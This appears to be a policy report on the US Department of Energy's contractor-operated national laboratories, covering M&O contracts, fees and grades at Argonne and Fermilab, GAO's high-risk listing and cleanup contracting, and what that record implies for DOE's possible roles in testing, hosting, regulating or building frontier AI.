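# Contractor-run national laboratories and the Department of Energy's management record: what they show about its capacity to govern AI

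## The Department of Energy, its laboratories and the question of AI

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is the cabinet department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, a large share of its research in the physical sciences, and federal programmes on electricity and fuels. It also supplies the reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers, and cleans up land and groundwater contaminated by decades of weapons production. The department was created in 1977 but descends from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The project's sites passed to the Atomic Energy Commission after the war and then, through a short-lived successor, to DOE.

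Much of this work happens at 17 national laboratories, all owned by the government. At 16 of them, an outside organisation (a university, a company or a consortium) employs the staff and runs the work, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), which has sites in Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Oregon and works mainly on fossil fuels. In *Director's Corner*, a column he wrote as NETL's director, Brian Anderson describes it as the only national laboratory that the government also operates.

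Contractors usually run the laboratories under management and operating (M&O) contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.601 Definition* reserves the term for contracts to run a government-owned or government-controlled establishment devoted mainly to one or more of the agency's major programmes. Stanford University runs SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, and UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the non-profit Battelle Memorial Institute, runs Oak Ridge. A laboratory's director and most of its scientists and engineers are employees of the contractor, not the federal government.

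The 16 contractor-run laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC meets a long-term research need that an agency's own staff or ordinary contractors could not meet as well. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* gives an FFRDC more access to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive, than a normal contractor gets. In return, the FFRDC accepts limits on competing with private firms. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to FFRDCs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains, which makes it easier to recruit scientists who could earn more elsewhere.

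Different parts of DOE oversee different laboratories. The grouping below follows the Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratories* page.

| Part of DOE | Laboratories | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC, Thomas Jefferson | Mostly unclassified research, from particle physics to computing |
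| National Nuclear Security Administration | Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia | Nuclear weapons and national security research |
| Office of Environmental Management | Savannah River | Applied research, including cleanup |
| Other offices | Idaho, National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory), NETL | Nuclear power, renewable energy and efficiency, fossil fuels |

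The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that designs, maintains and produces nuclear weapons and works against their spread. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts eight contractor-run NNSA sites, only three of which are national laboratories. The Office of Environmental Management (EM) cleans up 15 sites contaminated by nuclear weapons production and nuclear research. As of April 2026, EM estimated that the remaining work could last until 2100 and cost between $641 billion and $840 billion, according to GAO (2026). An audit finding about a cleanup site or a plutonium plant may therefore not apply to a laboratory such as Argonne.

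More than 90 percent of DOE's annual budget goes to contractors, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). The office's *Inspector General FY 2027 Congressional Justification* estimates that contractors pass 30 to 50 percent of what they receive on to subcontractors. Of the $46.3 billion that DOE committed to contracts in fiscal year 2023, about $36.7 billion, or 79 percent, was for management and operating (M&O) contracts, according to GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2024).

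The workforce is also mostly contractors. *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, a 2024 essay by Daniel Poneman, counted more than 95,000 contractor staff at the laboratories and some 14,000 federal officials supervising them, "at least theoretically". Poneman's own job included that supervision when he was deputy secretary of energy from 2009 to 2014.

### Why people look to DOE for AI

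Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now develop almost all of them. Poneman thinks this large difference from the atomic bomb rules out any simple plan for an AI "Manhattan Project", since the leading people, intellectual property and investment are in the private sector. He still argues for a large DOE role, saying that the institutions the Manhattan Project left behind have things that AI companies and other agencies lack.

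One of these is computing. As of September 2025, DOE operated the world's three fastest supercomputers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). They were El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. The ranking is an achievement, but it does not show how DOE's machines compare with the clusters that AI companies run, most of which are not on the public lists.

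The machines are useful partly because their simulations of nuclear reactions, ageing materials and weapons effects generate data that nobody else has. The laboratories also hold decades of scientific data, much of it never prepared for training AI. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says AI companies are interested in the laboratories because developers are running into limits on the good training data they can collect from the internet or generate artificially, and the laboratories can make more.

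Nuclear weapons expertise and experience in keeping secrets are harder to find outside DOE. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon needs people who can judge whether the model's answers are right. Those people hold clearances and work with information that the law keeps secret, so the company cannot simply hire a few physicists and run the test in its own office. DOE and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and Poneman describes the habit as deeply ingrained in the contractors' culture.

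The department already does some AI work. It leads the Genesis Mission, a national programme that joins AI to supercomputers and scientific instruments. In November 2025 it created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum under the under secretary for science (McKenzie, 2025, *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*). The same under secretary oversees 13 of the 17 laboratories, according to the department's *Leadership* page. The department's *What is Super Intelligence?* page uses "Super Intelligence" for machine learning systems in general, while most researchers reserve the word for machines that far exceed human ability.

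### Four jobs that DOE might do

Proposals to give DOE a bigger role in AI can mean at least four things: testing models, hosting secure computing, regulating developers, or running a large government AI project. A department could be good at one of these and bad at another.

Testing means finding out, ideally before a model's release, whether it can do things such as give real help with a nuclear or biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. The work requires very little construction, but it does require weapons scientists, cleared staff, sound methods and enough independence to report an unwelcome result about a company that may also be a partner. DOE already does some of this testing. The 2025 strategy describes AI models for nuclear nonproliferation work that also help the department assess the nuclear risks of outside companies' models, and a testbed at Livermore where staff look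 for weaknesses in AI systems meant for the energy sector.

Hosting secure computing means supplying the machines, electricity and protection for running another organisation's model. CSIS notes that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. In 2025, DOE identified 16 sites on its own land as possible locations for AI data centres. A host has to keep out foreign intelligence services and prevent rival companies from seeing each other's work. Poneman cites Idaho National Laboratory as a precedent for the second task, because it helps competing reactor developers and uses separate teams of scientists to keep each firm's designs confidential.

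On the first task the evidence is mixed. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that various contractors were still assessing their cybersecurity against outdated requirements. Some sites took direction from the local DOE office but not from the department's chief information officer, and some resisted central efforts as "unfunded mandates". These findings do not flatly contradict Poneman's account of a culture of secrecy, since he writes mostly about nuclear secrets and the inspector general audits the unclassified systems. But CSIS points out that AI training pipelines, data staging areas and cloud tools often sit in the less restricted spaces around the classified core. The weaker record on unclassified systems may therefore be the relevant one for a company worried about the theft of an unreleased model.

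Regulating AI developers is different from managing contractors. A regulator writes rules, inspects, grants or refuses permission, and penalises firms that resist. DOE has power over its M&O contractors because it owns the site, pays the bills and can give the contract to someone else. None of that applies to a company that trains a model with its own money in its own data centre. DOE's nuclear history is of little help here, since a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses commercial reactors. Poneman wants Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, but he does not say that DOE should enforce it. If DOE did, it would be in the awkward position of policing its own partners, because it is trying to attract AI developers to its land and laboratories.

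The last job is a large government AI project, in which DOE would buy or build computing on a national scale and perhaps train models itself. Ordinary project management skills matter most here: estimating costs honestly, settling the design before building, choosing suppliers, and noticing early that the schedule has slipped. DOE has plenty of practice. As of January 2026, it was managing 80 construction and equipment projects at contractor-run laboratories and sites, with a combined cost of up to $65.5 billion, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026). But its record on costs is worrying. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reported that cost overruns on NNSA's major construction projects had grown from $2.1 billion in its 2023 assessment to $4.8 billion.

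### What the record might show

GAO has had DOE's contract management on its list of high-risk federal activities since 1990. An obvious argument against giving the department a bigger role in AI is that an agency that has struggled for over three decades to control its contractors and building projects should not take charge of a technology that moves faster and may be more dangerous.

The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the offices and contractors behind the overruns would also handle AI. It also assumes that the AI job requires the skills DOE lacked in those cases, which looks more plausible for a national computing project than for a team of physicists questioning a chatbot. A poor record at DOE is a reason to choose another body only if that body would do better, and few others have weapons scientists with security clearances to spare. Does DOE's long history of contract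 and project trouble count against giving it any of the four jobs, and if so, which?

*Governance capacity* is the ability to carry out an assigned public task competently, on time, securely and accountably. An agency can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a laboratory might produce an excellent evaluation of an AI model six months after the company released it, or a fast one that nobody outside the laboratory can check.

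An agency can have legal authority, which is a power or duty conferred by statute, and still lack the capacity to act on it. A law still in force requires DOE to hire people who can judge independently, before construction begins, whether the cost of an expensive energy project is reasonable. DOE no longer employs any of them, as NOTUS's *The Energy Department Is Failing to Meet Oversight Requirements, Congress’ Watchdog Says* reported from a GAO review, and the office it named as a substitute lost about 60 percent of its staff in 2025.

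AI testing is the reverse case. Livermore or Los Alamos may be able to examine a frontier model better than anyone else in government, but their expertise does not entitle them to a model that a company declines to share. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2025 would require developers of the most advanced systems to have them evaluated by DOE. Such a law would give DOE this authority but would not by itself provide evaluators, and DOE could be left with another duty that it lacks the staff to perform.

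Staffing is the part of DOE's capacity that can change fastest. The department lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees during 2025, over a fifth of the total, through resignation programmes, retirements and other personnel actions, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. These figures cover the federal staff who supervise the work and exclude the far larger contractor workforce at the laboratories. The Inspector General's office is also shrinking. Its budget covered the equivalent of 355 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025 and 272 in 2026, and the request for 2027 would pay for 237. The laboratories may therefore keep nearly all the scientists who make DOE attractive for AI work while the department loses the officials and auditors who would be accountable for that work.

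## How a management and operating contract works

In 1943 the University of California agreed to run a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, for the army's Manhattan Project. The army owned the site and paid the bills, and the university employed the scientists. This wartime arrangement has lasted more than eighty years. The university is still one of the three members of Triad National Security, the consortium that runs Los Alamos, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026).

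The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* gives two reasons for the model's design: the army wanted the best scientists it could get, and it wanted the job finished. Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to gain "the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry".

Recruiting scientists and borrowing private management are separate aims that favor different contractors. A university attracts physicists but may know little about running a large construction site, while an engineering company has the opposite strengths. Several current contractors are partnerships of the two. For example, the University of California and the construction company Bechtel both belong to the group that runs Lawrence Livermore.

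The rules are now in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers purchasing across the government, and in a DOE supplement with standard clauses for these contracts. In 2025 the government began rewriting the regulation. In the version that the Department of Energy (2025) posted, the new text gives FFRDCs their own subpart. It also drops the criteria for identifying an M&O contract. GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, called those criteria unnecessary.

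### M&O contracts, FFRDCs and everything else

M&O is a type of contract, while FFRDC is a status that an institution holds. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* requires an FFRDC to have a written sponsoring agreement that sets out its mission and provides for periodic review. At DOE's laboratories, the M&O contract serves as that agreement under the department's standard clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *970.5235-1 Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024).

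At least once every five years, DOE must review whether it still needs each FFRDC. According to the DOE Office of Science, the review considers whether the technical need persists, whether someone else could meet it, whether the management is cost-effective, and whether the centre has remained objective, independent and able to respond quickly. The review covers the centre itself, and DOE decides separately whether the current contractor should keep running it.

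In July 2026, 16 of DOE's 24 M&O contracts were for FFRDCs. The other eight include those for Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear warheads, the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, a Kansas City factory that makes non-nuclear weapon parts, and the country's emergency oil reserve. GOCO sites therefore include factories and storage caverns as well as laboratories.

Most cleanup work is not done under M&O contracts. At Los Alamos, for example, Triad runs the laboratory under an M&O contract with NNSA, while a different company, N3B, cleans up old waste under a contract with the Office of Environmental Management. A report of "contractor problems at Los Alamos" could therefore refer to either company.

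The table compares an M&O laboratory with three other ways in which the government gets research done.

| Arrangement | Who owns the site | Who employs the staff | Who sets the work | What the government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M&O laboratory | Government | Contractor | DOE sets the programme, the contractor chooses the methods | Allowable costs and a small fee |
| Ordinary procurement | Usually the contractor | Contractor | The buyer specifies a product or service | A price, or costs and a fee, for that product or service |
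| Research grant | Usually the recipient | Recipient | The recipient proposes and runs the project | Support for the project, without a fee |
| Federally staffed laboratory, such as NETL | Government | Government, with contractors in support | The agency | Salaries and running costs |

### Who decides, who pays and who bears a loss

Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory outside Chicago, publishes its contract, so readers can follow the arrangement clause by clause. The contractor, Fermi Forward Discovery Group (FermiForward), is a company that exists only to run Fermilab, and its parent organisations must guarantee its performance.

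The Department of Energy's *Prime Contract No. 89243024CSC000002* (2025) requires DOE to authorise all direct work but lets the contractor choose the specific methods. The statement of work is deliberately general and does not guarantee any particular project, so DOE can give the laboratory new kinds of work without holding a new competition. Fermilab's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* shows that a clause on the Genesis Mission, DOE's AI programme, had been added to the contract by August 2026.

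FermiForward must also follow a long list of DOE directives. If the laboratory's director thinks of a better way to meet one of them, the director can propose it to the contracting officer, the federal official with authority to sign and change the contract. The officer has 60 days to answer or to set a decision date up to 60 days later.

The contractor pays wages and suppliers from a special bank account that DOE funds. The contractor may charge only allowable costs, and the parties have agreed in advance on how to treat some unusual ones. For example, FermiForward can charge the net cost of the Fermilab swimming pool if the contracting officer approves, but it cannot charge for extra pay to staff who wear radiation monitors.

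Auditors check the cost claims later, sometimes years later. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Fermi Research Alliance, LLC's Costs Incurred and Claimed* (2026) audited the previous contractor's costs for fiscal years 2021 and 2022. It came out in March 2026, more than a year after that contractor had left.

FermiForward bears little financial risk. DOE normally reimburses it for defending employees against lawsuits over their work. The contract caps the company's liability for certain obligations involving property and litigation at 1.25 times the year's maximum fee. That cap is about $6.4 million, less than the laboratory spends in a week.

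The government handles most daily contact with the contractor through a site office. The Fermi Site Office, for example, acts as landlord, supplies the federal directors for large projects and evaluates the contractor. The contracting officer has the formal power to stop work and refuse costs, and can set the year's goals alone if the two sides cannot agree. The law reserves some decisions for federal officials.

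But much of what these officials know comes from the contractor. FermiForward's self-assessment is the "principal means" of determining whether the company is complying with the work statement and goals. Its board also runs an internal assurance system, and DOE can supervise more or less closely depending on how well that system works. Several commissions have taken up the old dispute over how far DOE should rely on such systems.

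### Fees and grades

Each year DOE and the contractor attach a performance plan to the contract. At the Office of Science's ten laboratories, the plan has eight goals: three for science and research facilities, one for the contractor's leadership, and four for operations (safety, business systems, buildings and security). DOE can name a few "notable outcomes" under each goal, which are specific things it wants done that year. A contractor that misses one gets less than a B+ on the related objective.

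A B+ means the contractor met expectations. The DOE Office of Science says it set that standard very high, and that a lower mark does not necessarily mean unsatisfactory work. The offices that fund research grade the science, and grades from offices that spend more carry more weight. The site office grades operations, and the Office of Science's leaders grade leadership.

DOE uses the grades to set the contractor's fee in two steps. It first combines the grades into a final score for science and another for operations, with leadership counting for a quarter of each. The science score then determines what share of the available fee the contractor has earned, and the operations score can reduce that share. These rates come from the Department of Energy's *Modification No. 006* (2025), which contains Fermilab's 2025 plan.

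| Grade | Score | Fee earned for science | Multiplier for operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 4.1–4.3 | 100% | 100% |
| A | 3.8–4.0 | 97% | 100% |
| A- | 3.5–3.7 | 94% | 100% |
| B+ | 3.1–3.4 | 91% | 100% |
| B | 2.8–3.0 | 88% | 95% |
| B- | 2.5–2.7 | 85% | 90% |
| C+ | 2.1–2.4 | 75% | 85% |
| C | 1.8–2.0 | 50% | 75% |
| C- | 1.1–1.7 | 0% | 60% |
| D or F | 0–1.0 | 0% | 0% |

None of the fee in Fermilab's contract is guaranteed, but the fee is small. The maximum for a full year is $5.147 million, just under 1 percent of the estimated $531 million of work on which the parties based it. Moving from a B+ to an A in science would earn the contractor, FermiForward, about $309,000 more, which its member organisations would share.

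The table also gives more weight to science than to operations. A contractor that gets a C- in science earns no fee. One that gets a C- in operations, which DOE defines as systems that demonstrably hinder the laboratory's mission, still keeps 60 percent of whatever its science grade earned by default. The contracting officer can cut the fee further, and special provisions cover safety and security failures.

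### How a contractor keeps the job

A longer contract is worth more to the contractor than the fee. Fermilab's contract has a base term of five years, to the end of 2029, and the contractor, FermiForward, can earn up to 15 more through "award terms", extensions that DOE grants for good grades. The Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2025) sets the conditions. For the first extension, of 36 months, FermiForward needed at least a B+ in both science and operations in 2025. In each of the next two years it needs an A- in science and a B+ in operations. Each later year with good grades earns another 12 months.

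If FermiForward does not earn the first extension, it cannot earn any of the later ones. After a serious failure of management controls, DOE can also take back up to three years already earned. But in October 2025 DOE and FermiForward loosened the test for the later extensions. In addition to the two overall ratings, the old test required a B+ on every science goal and a B- on every operations goal. Now only the overall ratings count, so a strong mark on one goal can make up for a poor mark on another.

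When a contract runs out, DOE can hold a competition or extend the contract without one. DOE says it prefers competition, but in practice it considers the contractor's record, the disruption a change would cause, and whether anyone else is likely to bid. The DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* shows that Stanford has run SLAC since 1962 and Battelle has run Pacific Northwest since 1965, and that neither has ever faced a competition. Oak Ridge last had one in 1999. Of the office's ten laboratories, only Fermilab and Thomas Jefferson have had one since Brookhaven's in 2015.

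### Argonne and Fermilab

At Argonne, also near Chicago, the system ran smoothly. The University of Chicago had managed the laboratory since it was founded in 1946, and won again when DOE put the contract out to competition. On July 31, 2006, the Department of Energy (2006) announced a five-year, $2.5 billion contract with UChicago Argonne, a company the university owns. Two engineering firms would help manage business and nuclear operations. The company could earn up to $5.3 million a year and, if it performed well, keep the contract for a total of 20 years.

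UChicago Argonne stayed for all 20 years, earning every one of its 15 award terms and extending the contract to its latest possible end date, September 30, 2026. DOE then chose not to hold a competition. On July 14, 2026, it announced a five-year renewal starting October 1, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. The announcement gave no contract value, as ExchangeMonitor's *DOE extends Univ. of Chicago contract at Argonne National Lab* (2026) pointed out, and the university's account gives no fee. When this term ends in 2031, Argonne will have gone 25 years without a competition.

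The grades support the decision to renew. The DOE Office of Science's *Argonne National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* lists an A for scientific work and nothing below a B+. The contractor earned $6 million, or 94 percent of its fee, according to WTTW News' *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026), which implies a maximum of about $6.4 million. Argonne's budget has roughly doubled since 2006, to more than $1 billion a year according to the DOE Office of Science's *Contract Management*. The fee has therefore shrunk from about 1 percent of the budget to little more than half a percent.

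In that evaluation, DOE also recorded several serious incidents with reactive chemicals, and staff had understated the contents of a radioactive waste shipment. Argonne had to suspend waste shipments but still got a B+ for safety, which means "meets expectations." Either the incidents were less serious than they sound, or that standard is softer than DOE claims.

The University of Chicago was also the leading partner at Fermilab, with very different results. From 2007 the laboratory's contractor was Fermi Research Alliance, which combined the university with Universities Research Association, a consortium of universities. DOE gave the alliance a failing grade for 2021. James Decker, who had spent decades at DOE's Office of Science, including many years as its second-in-command, called that evaluation "one of the most scathing I have seen".

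Fermilab's 2024 marks were also poor. It got a C for business systems, the lowest grade among the ten laboratories, and ranked last in all but one category, according to WTTW News' *Report Card Slams Budget Mismanagement, Safety Concerns at Fermilab* (2025). The contractor had hired more people than its budget could support, and in August 2024 the laboratory shut down most work and made employees take time off to save money. DOE cut the contractor's fee by more than $1 million.

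By then DOE was already holding a competition. Associated Universities, which runs observatories for the National Science Foundation, was among the prospective bidders, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The DOE Office of Science (2024) announced on October 1, 2024, that the winner was FermiForward, made up of the University of Chicago, Universities Research Association and two newcomers, the engineering firm Amentum and the consultancy Longenecker & Associates.

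So the two organisations behind the old contractor were also central to the new one. In a letter quoted in Physics World's *US Department of Energy announces new Fermilab contractor*, a group of Fermilab whistleblowers complained that DOE was "for the status-quo". DOE replied that FermiForward is a different legal entity with different partners and commitments. DOE has not said how many bids it received, so it is hard to know whether it had a better choice.

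FermiForward took over Fermilab in January 2025, and the grades for project management and leadership rose from C+ to B that year. WTTW News' *Federal Report Card Scores Show Positive Trend for Argonne and Fermilab Contractors* reported that the laboratory still got a B, just below expectations, on five of its eight goals, and that its mark for scientific work fell from A- to B+. A substation fire had kept its main accelerator out of action since September 2024, which may explain the lower science mark. In April the laboratory found a projected budget gap of $29 million, which DOE called a "repeated challenge". The laboratory closed the gap by the end of the year.

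FermiForward earned 91 percent of the $3.86 million available for its first nine months, the share the fee table sets for a B+ in science with no deduction for operations. So the contractor fell short on most of its eight goals but received the same fee as if it had met expectations on all of them. It also passed the first year's test for an award term, but a B+ in science will not be enough to pass in the next two years.

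### Why the incentives are weak

Economists would call this a principal–agent problem, because DOE hires a contractor to act for it and cannot fully see or control what the contractor does. DOE pays the costs, so the contractor gains little from saving money. The maximum fee does not rise when a year's work costs more than planned, which removes one temptation to overspend. It does not rise when the contractor saves money either, so savings increase the fee the contractor earns only if they improve its grades.

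The grades depend on what DOE can find out, and Fermilab is a worrying case. The DOE Office of Science's *Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory FY 2023 Report Card* gave business systems a B+ and the contractor's leadership an A-. A year later, DOE's evaluators described two years of budget mismanagement that had required "drastic actions". If the later account is right, DOE missed a problem that was already under way when it gave the first grades, and that the contractor's managers were much better placed to see.

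The last resort is to replace the contractor, but the threat is not very credible. Running Fermilab takes rare expertise and pays at most about $5 million a year. In a 2023 *Science* article quoted in Slashdot's *Major Shake-Up Coming For Fermilab*, Decker doubted that many organisations could compete for the contract. Replacing the contractor also leaves most of the staff in place, and Decker said that people who have worked somewhere for 30 years respond to calls for change with "This is the way we've always done it."

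Fees can matter more at other sites. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the NNSA contractor earned about $13 million of a possible $32 million in performance-based incentives for fiscal 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. NNSA ties part of its fees to clearly defined milestones, which are easier to set for completing part of a plant than for doing good physics.

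Weak fees may not matter much, because universities run laboratories for the prestige and talent they bring, not for the fee. Decker said that both Fermilab and the University of Chicago benefit from their relationship because it helps them attract the best talent. The 2006 Argonne contract fits this view. The new company and its partners promised to put $15.5 million into the laboratory over five years, more than half of the maximum $26.5 million they could earn in fees.

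On this view, long tenure is useful. A contractor that expects to stay for decades has reason to recruit young scientists and start work that will take fifteen years to produce results, and it will be embarrassed if the laboratory declines. Frequent competitions for the contract would discourage long-term planning and unsettle the staff. Public grades then motivate the contractor more than the fee attached to them, because a university president does not want the university's laboratory to be publicly ranked last.

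Argonne's record fits this argument about reputation, but Fermilab's does not. The University of Chicago had the same reputation to protect at both labs, yet Fermilab's budget trouble came back even after DOE published bad grades for it. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Fermilab has a single research field and was managing more than $5 billion of construction projects, but the university's concern for its reputation still wasn't enough to prevent the trouble there.

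Fermilab earned an A- for its scientific work in 2024, the same year it received the C for business systems. The difference may arise because physicists at other institutions judge the laboratory by its papers, but few know or care how it forecasts its payroll. Decker also noted that contractors sometimes have to choose between paying for research and paying for required upgrades, and concern for reputation pushes them toward the research. Reputation is therefore a good reason to trust a laboratory with work that outside experts can check. It would be a weaker reason to trust one with classified tests of AI models, because hardly anyone outside the government could read the results and judge the contractor by them.

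## What GAO's high-risk list says about the department

DOE grades its contractors, but it also chose them and has reason to hope they do well. GAO, which works for Congress, judges both the department and the contractors. Since the early 1990s, GAO has kept a list of government operations that it considers seriously vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement, or in need of transformation. The latest edition, *High-Risk Series* (2025), has 38 entries.

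An entry can cover one programme, part of an agency, or a government-wide problem such as cybersecurity. Size can help put something on the list. GAO listed Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1990 partly because of its size, complexity and susceptibility to mismanagement.

GAO listed DOE's contract management the same year. In its 2015 entry on DOE, *Department of Energy's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*, GAO attributed the listing to the department's record of inadequate management and oversight of contractors, which had left it vulnerable.

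An area must meet five criteria to leave the list, and GAO rates each one as met, partially met or not met. The definitions below follow GAO's *High Risk List*, and the ratings are from the 2015 entry.

| Criterion | What GAO looks for | DOE in 2015 | GAO's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | Strong support from the top | Met | The secretary set up a working group on projects, and DOE created a senior post to oversee management |
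| Capacity | Enough people and resources to fix the problem | Not met | Too few skilled contracting and project staff |
| Action plan | A plan that identifies root causes and solutions | Partially met | DOE had a plan from 2008 but kept finding new problems |
| Monitoring | Independent checks that the fixes work and last | Not met | DOE kept proposing new measures for continuing problems |
| Demonstrated progress | Evidence that the agency is carrying out the fixes and resolving the problem | Not met | Large projects still had cost and schedule trouble |

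GAO's "capacity" rating covers whether an agency has the people and money to fix the listed problem, not whether it could take on a new task such as governing AI. Leadership, capacity and planning are also means rather than results, so an agency can get some good ratings while its projects continue to run late.

### A shrinking entry

The 1990 designation covered contract management across the department. In January 2009 GAO removed the Office of Science because it had made progress, which left NNSA and EM. Those two offices accounted for almost 63 percent of DOE's discretionary funding in fiscal year 2015. In February 2013 GAO narrowed the entry again, to major contracts and projects with an estimated cost of $750 million or more, because DOE had become better at managing smaller ones.

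DOE met three of the five criteria in 2013 and only one in 2015, partly because GAO had narrowed the entry to exclude work that had improved. In 2013 GAO gave DOE credit for demonstrated progress largely because of projects costing less than $750 million, and then removed those projects from the entry. In 2015 it rated only the hardest work, which included seven major EM projects with estimated costs of up to $49.4 billion.

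The department has been on GAO's high-risk list since 1990, but the entry now covers much less of it. Oak Ridge, Argonne and the other Office of Science laboratories have been outside the entry for 17 years. The three NNSA laboratories are still covered.

Being off the list does not guarantee good management. Fermilab's budget crisis came 15 years after GAO removed the Office of Science, which oversees the lab, from the list.

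### Repeated attempts at reform

DOE has tried hard to get off the list. In 2008 it drew up a plan to deal with its ten most serious problems in managing contracts and projects. It closed most of them in 2011, reporting that it had mitigated most of the root causes. By then it had identified six more barriers, and in December 2014 it showed GAO a draft report with 21 new recommendations. GAO described a cycle of "announcing new corrective actions, declaring them successful, and then identifying more actions", and suspected that DOE had not found the real causes.

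Some of the 2014 recommendations were sensible. One would have DOE's own offices compare the alternatives for a new facility independently of the contractor that would build it. But DOE did not need six years of reform to see that the contractor may not be the best judge of whether to build. The recommendation is therefore weak evidence for the kinder reading of DOE's record, that it is learning because it keeps finding faults in itself.

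One cause was a shortage of contract staff. A 2013 DOE review found that contract specialists and officers made up less than 5 percent of the department's federal workforce but administered more than 90 percent of its budget. NNSA arranged help from the Army Corps of Engineers and hired outside experts. It aimed to have a workforce by 2019 that could deliver projects within their approved cost, schedule and scope. The overruns GAO reported in 2026 suggest that NNSA is still far from that goal.

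The department also had weak oversight of its contractors. In a summary archived in 2020, GAO noted that DOE and NNSA had not made sure that contractors audited more than $3.4 billion in subcontract costs. The six-year limit on recovering fraudulent or improper charges had already passed for some of those costs.

DOE has improved somewhat since 2015. In the 2019 entry, *DOE's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*, GAO raised DOE's rating for demonstrated progress and left the other four unchanged. In the February 2025 edition, which renamed the entry "Acquisition and Program Management", DOE's ratings were the same as in 2023, while ten other areas on the list improved and three got worse. GAO also marked DOE's entry as one that probably needs legislation as part of the remedy.

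The 2025 ratings reflect what agencies had done by the beginning of January 2025, so they do not account for that year's staff losses. The next edition is not due until early 2027. In February 2025, GAO also warned that NNSA was not monitoring how its latest reforms affected high-risk areas, so it would not know if a reform was prolonging an old problem. GAO had found much the same weakness in 2015.

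### What DOE does with GAO's advice

GAO also writes to the secretary of energy about the open recommendations it considers most urgent. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024) listed 27, the 2025 letter listed 30, and the 2026 letter listed 24.

| Letter | Open priority recommendations | Implemented since previous letter | Added | Removed from priority list without being implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
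| June 2024 | 27 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| April 2025 | 30 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The latest number is the lowest in six years, but only slightly below the 25 in the 2021 letter and the 26 in the 2022 letter. The number also depends on what GAO chooses to add or drop, so it is a poor measure of whether DOE is improving.

In January 2026 GAO reported that DOE had implemented 73 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, slightly below the government-wide rate of 77 percent. This suggests that the department does not ignore its auditors, though it still had 270 open recommendations in June.

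GAO noted in its 2026 assessment of NNSA's major projects that NNSA had implemented many of GAO's earlier recommendations, but the overruns have continued. The changes may have come too late for projects already under way. Better procedures may also not help much when an office lacks the people to use them.

### Cleanup contracts and cancelled awards

EM has been trying a new kind of contract since December 2019. Companies compete for a master contract covering up to 15 years of cleanup, and EM then negotiates task orders with the winner. Each order is meant to pay for a defined result, or "end state", so that the contractor has something to finish. EM copied elements of the contracts it had used at Rocky Flats and Fernald, where it had completed the cleanup.

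GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reported that by March 2025 the Office of Environmental Management (EM) had awarded 57 task orders worth nearly $20 billion, but only 29 had a defined end state. Some of the others were for support work, where an end state may not make sense. Of the nine completed orders GAO examined, three had no end state and the other six had an inconsistent record of achieving theirs. In three cases, EM reduced the work or carried some of it over after the award, which gave the contractor an easier target.

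Changes to requirements after the award added more than $500 million to the orders whose costs GAO reviewed. GAO measured growth by the increase in contract value, so some of this money may have paid for extra work. But one order in Nevada grew by 150 percent, and one at Oak Ridge grew by $217 million. Growth on that scale suggests that EM had not decided what it wanted when it agreed on the price.

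Costs generally grew least under the types of contract that put more of the risk on the contractor, but EM more often used types that left the risk with the government. Contract type may not be the only reason for the difference, because companies are more willing to accept a fixed price for predictable work, which would probably have had less cost growth anyway.

EM's bargaining position is also weak. Companies compete before EM has defined most of the work, and EM later negotiates the price of each task order with only one of them. GAO found that contractors also have considerable influence over how EM defines the end states. If the department bought AI computing this way, it would need officials who knew what the machines should cost, because it would have no rival bids to compare.

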